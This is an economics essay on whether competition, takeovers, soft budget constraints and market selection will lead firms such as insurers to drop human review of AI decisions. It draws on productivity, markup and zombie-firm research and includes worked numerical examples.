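George Stigler, a Chicago economist, rejected the concept of X-inefficiency in *The Xistence of X-Efficiency* (1976). He argued that a firm whose staff work less hard produces less of what it sells but more leisure, which people also value, so nothing is wasted. Leibenstein replied in *X-Inefficiency Xists* (1978) that Stigler's case ended in nonscientific appeals. Leibenstein's own theory did not assume that people always maximize anything. Perelman notes in *Retrospectives* (2011) that Stigler was protecting the classical assumption that firms minimize their costs. In a letter about Perelman's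 article, Frantz agrees that Stigler offered no evidence against X-inefficiency.

The disagreement affects what we should expect from a supervised insurer. If its managers know what human control costs and value the peace it brings, they will keep it until it costs more than that peace is worth to them. If they have never worked out the cost, a consultant who calculates it could lead them to end human control within a year, without any change in the market.

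### Closing weak firms or changing the survivors

Researchers have repeatedly found better-run firms where competition is stronger. Bloom and Van Reenen (2007), in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*, interviewed managers at 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany. The interviewers scored 18 practices, such as how a firm tracks its output and rewards good work, and the managers didn't know they were being scored. Firms with higher scores were more productive and more profitable. Bad management was more common where competition was weak and in family firms that had passed to the eldest son. These two factors accounted for about half of the long tail of badly managed firms.

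But such a pattern could come from selection or from better management at the surviving firms. Syverson (2012), in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, explains that either process removes the bottom of the productivity range, which raises the average and narrows the spread. He found all three effects among American producers of ready-mixed concrete. Concrete is expensive to transport, so a plant competes mainly with others nearby, and areas with more construction tend to have more plants close together. Plants in those areas had a higher minimum productivity, a higher average and a narrower spread than plants elsewhere.

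In *Why Is Productivity Correlated With Competition?* (2020), Matthew Backus used the same industry to separate the two explanations. He first checked whether productive plants held a larger share of sales in more competitive markets, as they should if competition moves customers toward them. He then modeled each plant's decision to close, to correct for the weak plants that had disappeared from the data. Finally, he compared plants across the whole productivity range. Competition should mainly change the bottom of the range if it works by closing weak plants, but it can also raise the middle and top if it changes how plants operate.

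None of the three tests showed more selection in competitive markets. Productivity seemed to respond directly to competition, perhaps because plants specialized or managers worked harder. If insurers respond in the same way, a supervised insurer that loses its market power is more likely to change how it handles claims than to close. However, concrete is an unusual product, and Backus compared markets with different amounts of ordinary competition, not markets before and after a much cheaper technology arrived.

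Iron ore mines around the Great Lakes had faced no foreign competition in their home market for nearly a century. Then, in the early 1980s, Brazilian producers offered ore in Chicago at much lower prices. Schmitz (2005), in *What Determines Productivity?*, found that output per worker in the US and Canadian industries doubled within a few years, after changing little in the previous decade. Materials productivity rose by more than half. He traced most of the gains to changes in work practices. The old practices had kept more people on the job than the work required and left machines idle for longer.

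The mines' rules about who may do a job resemble a rule that only a person may approve a claim. They lasted for years while the mines faced little competition, then gave way quickly once Brazilian ore threatened everyone's livelihood. This suggests that market power can protect human control for a long time without making it better able to survive competition. The comparison is imperfect because an overstaffed repair crew only adds cost, while a claims handler may also catch mistakes.

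Loyal customers can also protect a firm. Syverson, Lucia Foster and John Haltiwanger studied producers of near-commodities such as white bread and cardboard boxes. They found that a shift in demand for a producer's goods affected its chance of survival four times as much as an equal shift in its physical productivity. A supervised insurer that customers trust might therefore survive with higher costs than its rivals, even if that trust has nothing to do with its human reviewers.

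### How much room firms have

Economists disagree about how much market power firms have. *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger, 2020) estimates that the average US markup rose from 21% above marginal cost in 1980 to 61% in 2016. Hall (2018), using industry data and a different method, found a rise from 12% in 1988 to 38% in 2015.

Profit is a better guide than markup to how much a firm could spend on reviewers, because a markup of 61% also has to cover overheads such as research and head office. De Loecker and colleagues found that the average profit rate rose from 1% to 8% of sales. A new control cost of 8% of the price would use up that entire 8%. They also found that the median markup had not risen. The increase in the average markup came from firms that already had high markups and from customers moving to such firms, so the typical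 firm may have no more room for human control than it had in 1980.

Critics doubt even the rise in the average markup. James Traina (2018) pointed out that the main estimates leave out much of what firms spend on marketing and management. When he counted that spending as a cost of producing more output, markups rose far less. At a more basic level, Bond, Hashemi, Kaplan and Zoch (2021) showed in *Some Unpleasant Markup Arithmetic* that the usual method can't recover the markup from revenue alone, and most data sets record a firm's revenue but not how many units it sold.

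AI could make measured markups harder to interpret. An insurer's spending on claims handlers rises with every claim. If it replaces them with an AI system at a fixed yearly fee, its marginal cost falls and its measured markup rises, even though its customers may have as many alternatives as before.

The combined ratio gives a rough estimate of how much new cost US property and casualty insurers could absorb. In 2025, they kept about 7% of their premiums after claims and expenses. An average insurer could have paid a new control cost of 5% of premiums that year, but would have needed investment income to pay one of 8%. The margin would be smaller in an ordinary year, since 2025 was unusually good.

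### Competition and too much automation

If market power gives firms room to keep people, more competition should lead to more automation. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), by Falk and Tsoukalas, adds that competition can lead firms to automate more than is good for their own profits. *Marx, Keynes, and A.I.* (2026), by Ganz, presents this argument as a modern version of Marx's view that competition forces each firm to do things that harm business as a whole.

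Their model has N identical firms, and each chooses the share of its tasks, α, to automate. Automating a task saves the firm s, the worker's wage minus the cost of the AI. The displaced worker then has less to spend, which costs the industry ℓ in sales. The firm that automated the task bears only 1/N of that loss, and its rivals bear the rest. Each further task is also harder to automate, and k measures how quickly the difficulty grows. A firm acting alone chooses

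α = (s − ℓ/N)/k

If all the firms chose together to maximize their total profit, they would choose

α = (s − ℓ)/k

Both values must lie between 0 and 1. Their difference, ℓ(1 − 1/N)/k, is the excess automation, which grows with the number of firms.

For example, suppose a worker costs 100 and the AI costs 60, so s is 40. Displaced workers recover half of their lost pay elsewhere and would have spent 40% of the other half on the industry's products, so ℓ is 20. If k is 50, the results are:

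| Number of firms | Share of tasks automated | Gain in profit per task, compared with no automation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 4.00 |
| 2 | 60% | 3.00 |
| 10 | 76% | 0.76 |
| 100 | 79.6% | 0.08 |

All ten firms in the third row would earn more if they all stopped at 40%. But a firm that stopped there alone would give up savings and still lose sales because of its rivals' layoffs. A promise among the firms would not hold, since each would gain by breaking it.

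Better AI increases excess automation in this model. If an automated task produces more output, each firm expects to take customers from the others, but all the firms expand equally and none gains market share. Falk and Tsoukalas find that a basic income would not change the firms' choices, because people would receive it whether or not a firm automated their jobs. A tax on each automated task equal to the loss it causes rivals would eliminate the excess. In the example with ten firms, the tax would be 18, and the firms would automate 40% of their tasks.

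The mechanism depends on displaced workers being important customers of the same industry, but claims handlers spend little of their income on home insurance. If ℓ were 1 instead of 20, a single insurer would automate 78% of its tasks and ten competing insurers 79.8%, so market power would make almost no difference. Falk and Tsoukalas argue that the problem is worse in an economy with many industries, because layoffs in one reduce spending in all of them. They are probably right, but spreading the lost spending across industries also weakens market power as a protection, because even an insurer with no competitors would ignore the sales that restaurants and car makers lose because of its layoffs.

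The excess also disappears if displaced workers fully recover their income, and firms automate too little if the workers move to better-paid jobs. Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that layoffs are not yet large enough for their effect to be easy to detect. In the basic model, the number of firms is fixed and they all make the same choice, so human work disappears without any market selection.

Workers can slow automation in a way that this model leaves out. *Training Your Replacement* (Gans and Landry, 2026) models a worker whose job provides the training data for the AI that will replace her. She can stay productive and still obstruct the training, for instance by leaving unusual cases unlabeled, and claims handlers could do the same. A firm that pays only wages may then train its AI more slowly and adopt it less often than would be efficient, though Gans and Landry find that a credible bonus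 for completing the training would remove the delay. In April 2026, Meta began recording employees' keystrokes and screens to train AI systems. More than 1,600 employees signed a petition against the program, and Meta had scaled it back by June.

### Owners, buyers and the use of slack

Market power can keep rivals from driving the supervised insurer out of business, but it doesn't stop investors from buying its shares. Alchian and Kessel argued that monopolies should be run no less profitably than competitive firms, because whoever can make the most money from a monopoly will pay the most to own it. Suppose investors value the insurer at ten times its yearly profit. If it charges 100 per policy, it is worth 120 per policy with human control and 200 without. A buyer could pay 150, 25% more than the shares were worth to the old owners, and still gain 50 by dismissing the reviewers. An activist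 investor could seek the same gain by buying a smaller stake and pressing the board to dismiss them.

Alchian and Kessel made an exception for firms whose profits the state limits, and they counted insurance among the businesses in which the state regulates entry. If a regulator caps an insurer's profit at 12 per policy, its owners gain nothing when it saves the 8 it spends on human control. Wasteful spending then costs them nothing, and someone buying the company has no reason to pay extra for the chance to stop it. AT&T, a regulated telephone monopoly, took decades to replace its operators with machines. But Alchian and Kessel expected managers in this position to spend the money on things they enjoyed, such as lavish offices and agreeable colleagues, and managers might prefer these to human review of claims.

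Antitakeover laws make it possible to test how managers behave when they have less to fear from a takeover. Between the mid-1980s and the early 1990s, many US states passed laws that could delay a hostile buyer's merger with its target for several years. The laws applied to firms incorporated in the state, wherever their factories were. *Enjoying the Quiet Life?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2003) could therefore compare plants in the same state whose parent companies were incorporated in different states, which controlled for local business conditions.

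After a parent company gained protection, wages at its plants rose, especially for white-collar workers. It closed fewer old plants and opened fewer new ones, and productivity and profitability fell. In an earlier study of whole firms, the two economists had found that the laws raised annual wages by 1% to 2%. Managers apparently used their freedom to avoid conflict and difficult decisions rather than to expand their companies. Such managers would tend to keep human control at an insurer that already has it, because removing it would mean dismissing the claims department.

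The wage increase is small, which is less encouraging. If wages are a third of a firm's costs, a 2% wage increase adds less than 1% to its total costs, far below the 8% in the example.

Giroud and Mueller (2010), in *Does Corporate Governance Matter in Competitive Industries?*, found that firms' return on assets fell by about 0.6 percentage points on average after the antitakeover laws passed. The fall was concentrated in industries with little competition, and firms in competitive industries showed no significant change. Wages and overhead costs also rose only where competition was weak. Slack therefore seems to persist only where both rivals and hostile buyers put little pressure on managers. The legal scholars Catan and Kahan (2016) dispute this line of research. They argue that the laws changed little because boards could already block hostile buyers with a "poison pill", which dilutes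 the buyer's stake by letting other shareholders buy new shares cheaply.

Some insurers are harder to buy. A mutual insurer belongs to its policyholders and has no shares for an outsider to buy, and a founder with most of the votes can refuse any offer. Such owners can keep human control for as long as they want it and the price covers their costs. But they can also change their minds, and a founder can leave the firm to heirs who prefer the extra 8 per policy.

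Managers can also use their slack to remove human control. Handlers resign, disagree with their superiors and ask for raises, so a manager who wants a quiet life may prefer an AI system that does none of these things. She could dismiss the handlers even if they save more in wrongful payments than they cost. With a profit of 20 per policy, the insurer could absorb the cost of the extra errors for years before anyone investigated.

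## Firms and public bodies whose losses are covered

At a price of 85, the supervised insurer in the earlier example loses 3 on every policy, but it can stay open if someone else covers the loss. The Hungarian economist János Kornai examined organizations in this position in *The Soft Budget Constraint* (1986). An organization normally has to match its spending to its earnings, but its budget constraint softens when another institution, typically the state, will pay for the excess. The state can use subsidies, tax exemptions or soft credit, meaning loans on easier terms than the borrower could otherwise get. Kornai found extreme cases in socialist economies such as Hungary, Yugoslavia and China, and milder ones in mixed economies.

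In Kornai's definition, the constraint is softer when the organization thinks a rescue is more likely. Suppose the head of the supervised insurer rates the pain of dismissing her claims department at 4 and the pain of seeing the company close at 10. If keeping the department will bankrupt the company unless the government steps in, she keeps it when she puts the chance of a rescue above 60%. She decides before any money arrives, and her estimate may be wrong. In a later study with the same title, Kornai (2014) adds that the problem develops once organizations have come to expect bailouts, not from a single bailout.

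Kornai thought soft budgets make firms less efficient and less responsive to prices. A firm that expects a rescue has little reason to react when AI becomes cheaper than claims handlers, so a soft budget can keep it from copying its rivals as well as from closing. In Nelson and Winter's growth model, for example, a subsidy that kept the insurer's return above 16% would keep it from searching for new routines. But the managers could just as well spend the subsidy on something other than reviewers.

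Partial cover slows selection but doesn't stop it. For example, if outsiders pay half of a 5% control cost, the decline that takes 44 years without cover in the replicator equation takes 88 years.

### Why a lender keeps paying

Governments often rescue firms to prevent unemployment. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a lender interested only in profit may also rescue them. Suppose a bank lends 1 to a project that should finish within a year. After a year the project is unfinished, has earned nothing and needs another 1. If the bank pays, it will get back 1.5 in total.

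| The bank's decision | Total lent | Total repaid | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never lends | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stops after the first year | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Continues | 2 | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The bank would never have lent 2 to get back 1.5. But once it has lent the first 1, lending 1 more brings in 1.5 and cuts its loss from 1 to 0.5.

The bank makes the first loan because it can't yet tell poor projects from good ones, which finish on time. If a good project repays 1.2, lending is profitable on average as long as more than about 71% of applicants have good projects. The entrepreneur knows which kind she has. In the model, she gains from completing even a poor project but loses if the bank stops it halfway, so she wouldn't apply if she expected the bank to stop it. The bank would like to promise to stop poor projects, but after a year both it and the entrepreneur would be better off if it broke that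 promise.

Dewatripont and Maskin's solution is to divide the money among lenders. In their model, a bank can raise a poor project's expected return by monitoring it, which takes effort. Suppose the finished project pays either 4 or nothing. The best level of monitoring gives it a 75% chance of paying 4 and costs the bank 1.5 in effort, which leaves the 1.5 in the table. If the first bank has run out of money, it needs a second bank to provide the other 1. The second bank can't observe the monitoring. If it expects a 75% chance of success, it asks for 1.33 of the 4. The first bank then has less to gain, so it monitors less. If its monitoring costs rise with the square of the success rate, it monitors only enough for a 50% chance. The second bank anticipates this and asks for 2, which reduces the monitoring further, and so on until no deal is possible. The project stops, and entrepreneurs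 with poor projects don't apply for funding.

Divided lending also discourages good projects that take a long time to pay off. Human control could be one of them if its main benefit is to prevent an accident that happens once in 20 years. A single large bank would be more likely to wait. But it would also want as much of its money back as possible, and if dismissing the reviewers raised the repayment from 1.5 to 1.7, it might well make their dismissal a condition of the second loan. A government that covers losses to save jobs would want the firm to keep them.

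### How many firms lenders keep alive

Japanese banks faced this decision on a large scale in the 1990s. Share prices fell by about 60% within three years of their 1989 peak, and commercial land later lost about half its value. A bank that called in a bad loan had to write off some of its capital, which could push it below the international minimum. If it eased the borrower's terms instead, it had to set aside at most 15% of the loan rather than the usual 70%. Caballero, Hoshi and Kashyap call the insolvent firms that banks supported in this way "zombies" in *Zombie Lending and Depressed Restructuring in Japan* (2008).

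To identify zombies, they estimated the least interest each firm could have paid if it had borrowed on the best terms available. A firm that paid less was probably getting help, so they counted it as a zombie. They did not use low profits as the test, because industries full of zombies would then have looked unprofitable by definition. Zombies made up between 5% and 15% of the listed firms studied until 1993 and more than 25% in every year after 1994. These firms tended to be smaller and held about 15% of the assets.

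Lenders covered firms' losses less often where foreign competition was strong. In manufacturing, the zombies' share of assets rose from about 3% in 1981–1993 to 10% in 1996–2002, while in construction it rose from 4% to 20%. Caballero and colleagues suggest that protecting manufacturers from global competition would have required prohibitively large subsidies. If so, a lender could more easily protect a supervised insurer from a few local rivals than from a worldwide shift to automated claims handling.

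This protection hurt healthy firms. Zombie firms kept workers and customers, which raised wages and lowered prices, and healthy firms in the same industries invested less and added fewer jobs. Caballero and colleagues also cite research in which the firms that closed were, in many industries, more productive than those that survived.

Later studies mostly look at whether a firm earns enough to pay its interest. *The Walking Dead* (Adalet McGowan, Andrews and Millot, 2017), a study for the OECD, counted older firms that persistently struggled to do so. It found that where these firms held more of an industry's capital, the typical healthy firm invested less and grew more slowly, and less capital moved to productive firms.

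The newest counts vary widely, partly because of their definitions:

| Firms | Test | Share that are zombies |
|---|---|---|
| France, 2009–2023 | Profits below interest payments | 3.7% of firms, 8% of jobs |
| Japan, 2024 | At least ten years old, earnings below interest for three years | 14.3% |
| South Korea, listed firms, 2025 | Operating profit below interest for three years | 27.6% |
| South Korea, audited nonfinancial firms, 2025 | Operating profit below interest for one year | 39.9% |

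The French figures come from *Zombie Firms and Productivity* (Andler, 2026), which uses tax records for firms of all sizes. The zombies' share of jobs peaked at 9% in 2022, after the government's pandemic support. Fewer unproductive firms closed in industries with more zombies, but Andler found limited evidence that zombies slowed the growth of healthy firms. He also found that large multinationals can look like zombies in tax data because they move profits abroad. Correcting for this reduced the zombies' share of jobs at French multinationals from 14% to 10%.

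Sicari and Yoshioka, writing for the OECD, take the Japanese figure, up from 10.1% in 2019, from the credit research firm Teikoku Databank. *Zombie Companies Still on the Rise in Japan Due to Pandemic Loans* gives Teikoku's definition. Both Korean figures in the table are from Lee Dae-hee (2026), in the Korean outlet Pressian. *Chip boom masks Korea's growing zombie firm problem* (Park, 2026) reports a lower count from the Bank of Korea, 19.1% of nonfinancial companies at the end of 2025. In India, zombie firms fell from 8.1% of listed firms in 2017 to 5.5% in 2025, according to Business Standard's *Corporate India sheds zombie firms as debt-servicing capacity improves* (2026).

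These counts don't show how many firms use the cover to keep people in charge. The French data, which include small firms, suggest that most employers can't rely on lenders to cover a lasting loss. An insurer has even less chance than a builder of continuing to operate at a loss, because regulators can take control of it if its capital falls too low.

Governments can also make it harder for firms to have their losses covered. OECD Ecoscope's *The Walking Dead* (2017), a blog post on the OECD study, names weak insolvency rules, lenient banks and leftover crisis support for small firms as likely causes of zombie firms. The OECD working paper *Fear the walking dead* found that lower barriers to closing or restructuring a firm made exit more effective and helped the most productive zombies restructure. An insurer might survive restructuring but not keep its reviewers.

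### Hospitals, schools and public offices

Public bodies and charities can run deficits for years if a government or donor pays. Kornai (2014) objected to economists who applied his idea of the soft budget constraint only to loss-making socialist firms, since many kinds of organization can have one. Health care might seem especially shielded from selection, because patients often can't judge quality and someone else usually pays the bill.

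Chandra, Finkelstein, Sacarny and Syverson (2016), in *Health Care Exceptionalism?*, tested this with US hospitals, using records from Medicare, the public insurance program mainly for people over 65, on patients with conditions such as heart attacks and pneumonia. After adjusting for how sick patients were, they found that better hospitals had larger market shares and grew more over time. The relationship was stronger among patients who had more choice of hospital, so it probably reflects demand and not just location. Treating more patients may also make hospitals better, but that would not easily explain why the better ones went on to grow faster.

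Health care may not fully protect human control from selection. A hospital where doctors check an AI's treatment plans may gain patients if the checks save lives, but may lose them if the AI does better alone. Medicare patients are not choosing the cheapest hospital, however, since Medicare generally pays a set price for each kind of stay.

That price can put quality and cost in conflict. Suppose a hospital receives $10,000 per stay and spends $9,900 before adding $300 for the doctor's check. It loses $200 per patient, or $1 million a year on 5,000 patients. If the check attracts another 1,000 patients and costs rise in proportion, the loss grows to $1.2 million and the hospital needs more outside money.

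Where funding follows pupils, a school that pays teachers to check AI-graded work might attract families and still run a deficit. Charities depend on donors, who may regard human reviewers as overhead or as the reason to trust the charity.

A benefits office has no competitors that could take its applicants. Its relative size doesn't change, so the selection term in the Price equation is zero and any loss of human control must come from a change inside the office. That change can still be quick. Suppose the office decides 100,000 applications a year with a budget of $10 million. Each costs $100, including $30 for a caseworker's review. If the legislature cuts the budget by 10%, the office can still decide every application but can afford only about 67,000 reviews. It can let the AI decide the other third alone, shorten every review or make people wait.

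Market selection returns through procurement if the office hires a contractor to process the applications. Suppose a supervised contractor bids $100 per case and an automated one bids $97. If the lowest bid wins, the supervised contractor loses the whole contract over a 3% difference, rather than a few customers a year. The office could instead give up to 70 points for price and 30 for quality. If the cheaper bid gets all 70 price points and the other gets 70 × 97/100, or 67.9, the supervised contractor can win by scoring more than 2.1 points higher on quality. The people who write the tender therefore strongly influence whether human control survives, even where no law requires a human.

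Published ratings can have a similar effect by influencing which organizations patients, parents and funders choose. A rating based on waiting times favors automatic decisions, while one based on decisions overturned on appeal may favor human review. Elections apply less precise pressure. Voters may punish a government for wrongful benefit refusals, but they judge it on many other things, and most never apply for the benefit. They may also reward it for cutting spending on caseworkers.

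### Investors who pay for automation too early

Investors can also cover the losses of firms that remove people before doing so is profitable. Unlike a government protecting jobs, they expect an eventual profit, so their support is not always a soft budget constraint. Tests based on interest payments can fail to distinguish the two kinds of support. In *Tracking the Rise of Zombie Companies*, from the Smith School of Business, Wang notes that some fast-growing companies can't pay their interest but can keep refinancing to grow. By such a test, Tesla could once have counted as a zombie company. To exclude such firms, Wang, Dai and Altman average interest coverage over three years and add a second test of financial health.

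Lemonade's investors have covered its losses. At the rate it lost money in the third quarter of 2026, its $1.2 billion in cash and investments would last almost seven years, or a little over five if it kept $250 million as regulatory capital. Lemonade could therefore use an unprofitable kind of automation for years without being forced to close. This doesn't show that it automated too early, since its losses may have nothing to do with how it handles claims.

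Such funding could eliminate a competitor with lower costs. Suppose an automated insurer saves $8 per policy by dropping its reviewers but lets through errors that cost it $11 per policy. Its cost per policy is $91, compared with $88 at the supervised insurer. The automated insurer charges $85 anyway to gain customers, and the supervised insurer has to match the price. Each has 10 million policies.

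| | Supervised insurer | Automated insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per policy | $88 | $91 |
| Yearly loss at a price of $85 | $30 million | $60 million |
| Money available to cover losses | $90 million | $600 million |
| Years until the money runs out | 3 | 10 |

The supervised insurer closes before its rival, even though human control lowers its costs. The exception is when its managers take the rival's low price as a sign of low costs and copy the rival before that happens.

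How long investors keep funding a firm depends partly on what they have already spent. As in Dewatripont and Maskin's example, they may put in more money to recover part of an earlier investment, even if they now regret the project. An AI-run insurer owned by one rich technology company resembles the borrower with a single bank. A startup that needs new investors in every round is closer to the borrower with two, because the new investors know less about how well the firm is run and may refuse to invest.

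If the automated insurer outlasts its rival and raises its price to $95, it earns $4 per policy even though its method costs more. A new supervised insurer could then charge less and still make a profit, but only if it could raise the capital and find enough experienced handlers.

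## How fast less productive firms shrink and close

When nobody covers a high-cost firm's losses, how fast it shrinks or closes depends on selection strength, λ. Economists have estimated something close to λ, mainly for factories, whose records show inputs and output in more detail than those of other businesses.

### How far apart competitors are

Competing firms differ in efficiency by far more than 5%. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports productivity differences within narrow US manufacturing industries, where plants make similar things. In the average industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity produces 1.92 times as much, in inflation-adjusted sales, as one at the 10th percentile with the same measured inputs of labor, capital and materials combined. In China and India, the ratio is above five to one.

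A modest cost of human control would not move a firm far down its industry's productivity ranking. If productivity follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, an average US plant whose costs rose by 5% would drop from the 50th percentile of its industry to about the 42nd. A 10% increase would take it to the 35th percentile, and a 30% increase to the 15th. A well-run supervised firm could therefore have lower costs than many automated ones.

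The productivity gaps have not closed since Syverson measured them. Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2018) found in *Changing Business Dynamism and Productivity* that productivity dispersion in US manufacturing held steady or rose gradually until 2010. By then, a plant one standard deviation above its industry's average was roughly 1.5 times as productive as the average plant. Outside manufacturing, dispersion in output per worker has also risen since the late 1990s.

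A plant's productivity advantage fades over several years. Plants typically keep 60% to 80% of their advantage from one year to the next. Even if a plant keeps 80% each year, a 20% advantage shrinks to about 2% in ten years. A routine such as human approval of every claim could last much longer than such an advantage.

### What lets an inefficient firm keep its customers

Syverson argued in *Product Substitutability and Productivity Dispersion* that less efficient producers survive because their customers often can't easily switch to a more efficient one that charges less. Transport costs protect an inefficient ice plant, like a concrete plant, from a better one several hundred miles away. Customers may also like a particular design or brand, need fast delivery, or have dealt with the same supplier for years.

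He tested the idea on about 200,000 plants in 443 US industries. Productivity varied less in industries whose products are worth more per pound, which makes them cheaper to ship relative to their price. It varied more in industries that advertise heavily. Together, his measures explained only 7% to 12% of the differences between industries in how much productivity varied, partly because things like a long relationship with a supplier are hard to measure.

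Selection should be stronger among insurers than among ice plants because an insurance policy costs nothing to ship. But customers may find policies hard to compare, which would weaken selection.

### Efficient firms and profitable firms

Markets select for profit, and the most efficient firm isn't always the most profitable. Most data sets don't show this difference because they record a plant's sales but not its prices. Suppose one factory makes 110 boxes and sells them for $0.95 each, while another uses the same inputs to make 100 boxes and sells them for $1.05 each. The first has higher physical productivity, meaning more boxes per unit of input. But the second has slightly higher revenue productivity, because it takes in $105 and the first takes in $104.50.

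Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2005), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separated the two for US makers of eleven simple products, including bread, boxes, ice and concrete. In their model, a plant can operate profitably only if its profitability index, φ_i, is above a cutoff that applies to the whole industry:

φ_i = δ_i − w_i/ω_i

Here δ_i measures how much more than usual customers will pay for plant i's product, w_i is the price of its inputs, and ω_i is its output per unit of input, so the last term, w_i/ω_i, is the plant's cost per unit. Human control that costs $5 per unit lowers the index by 5, but the plant is as safe as before if its customers will pay $5 more per unit for human control.

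About 20% of the plants closed within five years. With demand held equal, a plant one standard deviation above average in physical productivity was 1.2 percentage points less likely to close. For demand, the difference was 5 points. The fourfold effect of demand described earlier compares one standard deviation of each, not equal percentage differences. A plant one standard deviation above average in demand sells about three times as much at the same price, while one standard deviation of physical productivity is a little over 20%. A control cost of 20% would therefore raise a plant's chance of closing within five years from about 20% to about 21%.

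New plants had higher physical productivity than established ones but charged less, so their advantage was smaller or absent when productivity was measured by sales. Similarly, an automated insurer that passes its savings on to customers might look no more productive than its rivals in the usual statistics, even while it takes their business.

### Do productive firms grow faster?

In US census data, less productive plants grow more slowly by most measures of productivity. Foster, Grim and colleagues (2017), in *Macro and Micro Dynamics of Productivity*, compared six ways of estimating productivity in the 50 largest manufacturing industries. With the simplest method, a plant that was 1% more productive than another of the same size increased its number of employees about 0.16% faster over the next year. A method that weights each input by its share of costs gave 0.19%. Three others gave between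 0.06% and 0.14%, and the last, which produced some implausible values, gave roughly zero.

These figures count a closure as the loss of all the plant's jobs. Among plants that stayed open, the simplest method gave only 0.07%, so closures account for more than half of the effect.

The link between productivity and growth has weakened over time. Decker and colleagues estimated the difference in annual growth between a plant with productivity one standard deviation above its industry's average and a plant with average productivity. They counted firms less than five years old as young.

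| Plants | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-tech, young firms | 13 points | 16 points | 9 points |
| High-tech, older firms | 6 points | 5 points | 3 points |
| Other manufacturing, young firms | 10 points | 9 points | 6 points |
| Other manufacturing, older firms | just over 5 points | just over 5 points | about half a point less |

In the published version of the study, Decker, Haltiwanger and colleagues (2020) argue that this weaker response explains a significant part of the decline in job reallocation, the rate at which US businesses create and cut jobs.

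*Declining Responsiveness at the Establishment Level* (Cooper, Haltiwanger and Willis, 2024) uses a model of how plants hire and dismiss workers to look for the cause of the decline. It considers greater market power, less patient managers, changes in the shocks that plants face, and higher costs of changing the workforce. The higher costs explain most of the decline, and market power explains very little. If this is right, AI could make selection stronger again by reducing the need to hire.

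### The case for weak selection

Bottazzi, Dosi and colleagues reach a different conclusion in *Corporate performances and market selection. Some comparative evidence*, which covers French and Italian manufacturers with at least 20 employees from around 1990 to 2004. The more productive firms consistently earned higher profits, but they grew little faster than the others, if at all. If insurance worked the same way, an insurer that kept human supervision would earn less than an automated rival but lose few customers to it.

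In *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth* (2015), Dosi, Moschella and colleagues found a similarly weak link between productivity and growth among 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States from 2000 to 2007. Growth depended more on whether a firm's relative productivity was rising or falling than on its level. Selection was somewhat stronger among small and medium-sized firms. They also note that productivity explained only about 3% to 5% of the variation in growth rates in the earlier French and Italian study.

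These results conflict with the census studies less than they seem to. Productive firms can grow faster on average even if productivity explains little about why any particular firm grows. In the US data, the simplest estimate is 0.16 and the standard deviation of productivity is 0.26, so a plant one standard deviation above average in productivity grows about 4 percentage points faster. Growth rates vary much more than that, with a standard deviation of around 20 points among Dosi and colleagues' French firms and 40 points among their British ones. Applied to those firms, the US estimate would explain about 4% of the variation in growth in the French case and 1% in the British one. This comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that much of the dispute is about what counts as a strong effect.

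Differences in the data explain some of the remaining gap. Dosi and colleagues couldn't distinguish a firm that closed from one that dropped out of the database for another reason, so they couldn't measure the effect on closures. They also left out firms with fewer than 20 employees, and all their US firms are publicly traded, so their sample probably includes few of the young firms that respond most strongly in the census data.

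The methods differ too. The census studies compare plants that start at the same size. Decker and colleagues show in their online appendix that in a model where firms can hire and dismiss freely, a productive plant that has already reached its best size has no reason to grow further, so a comparison that ignores size misses part of the link between productivity and growth. Bottazzi and colleagues also compared each firm with its own average, which hides any advantage that lasts for the whole period. Dosi and colleagues corrected for that and still found a weak link, so selection among established firms is probably weak.

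### How many years a control cost could last

In the replicator equation, the difference between two firms' growth rates is λ times the difference in their costs. If a control cost of 1% of the price slows growth as much as a 1% productivity disadvantage does, the census estimate of 0.19 is also an estimate of λ. The figures from Decker and colleagues give λ when divided by the standard deviation of productivity, which was about 0.40 in high-tech manufacturing.

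The table shows how long supervised firms would take to fall from half the market to a tenth.

| Estimate | λ per year | Control cost of 5% | Control cost of 10% | Control cost of 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older high-tech firms, 2000s | 0.075 | 590 years | 290 years | 98 years |
| All plants, cost-share method | 0.19 | 230 years | 120 years | 39 years |
| Young high-tech firms, 1990s | 0.40 | 110 years | 55 years | 18 years |

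All three values of λ reflect growth that plants actually achieved. They are below the 0.8 that an average US insurer's profits could pay for and far below Lemonade's 5, so most firms apparently don't put their whole advantage into expansion.

The calculation assumes that the control cost never changes, that no firm copies another, and that insurers respond to costs as factories do. It also uses job growth in place of market share growth. The true λ for a lasting control cost could well be higher. Firms have more reason to expand or contract when a cost difference will last than when it will fade within a few years, and errors in measuring productivity hide part of its effect on growth.

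The 30% column is the least reliable. Few firms have profit margins near that large, so a supervised firm would run out of money long before 39 years unless its customers paid more or someone covered its losses. The estimates also come from ordinary differences between plants, not from a technology that suddenly made one group much cheaper to run.

The decline could also stop partway. In many industries, unlike in the replicator equation, a firm with higher costs can charge more and lose only some of its customers. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson estimated that a concrete plant loses about 6% of its sales volume for each 1% increase in its price. If such a plant raised its price by 5% to cover the full cost of human control and its competitors didn't raise theirs, it would lose about a quarter of its volume. It could then stay at that smaller size if it still covered its fixed costs.

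### Closures without a cost disadvantage

Many firms close for reasons that have little to do with productivity. According to Cooper and colleagues, about 10.0% of US manufacturing plants closed each year in the 1980s and 8.3% in the 2000s. Estimates by Foster, Grim and colleagues imply that a 10% productivity disadvantage raises a plant's yearly risk of closing by only 0.5 to 0.6 percentage points. A supervised plant with that disadvantage would face a risk of just under 9% instead of 8.3%.

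Closure rates also vary by product. In the sample of eleven products, 9.0% of gasoline producers closed within five years, compared with 27.7% of processed ice plants.

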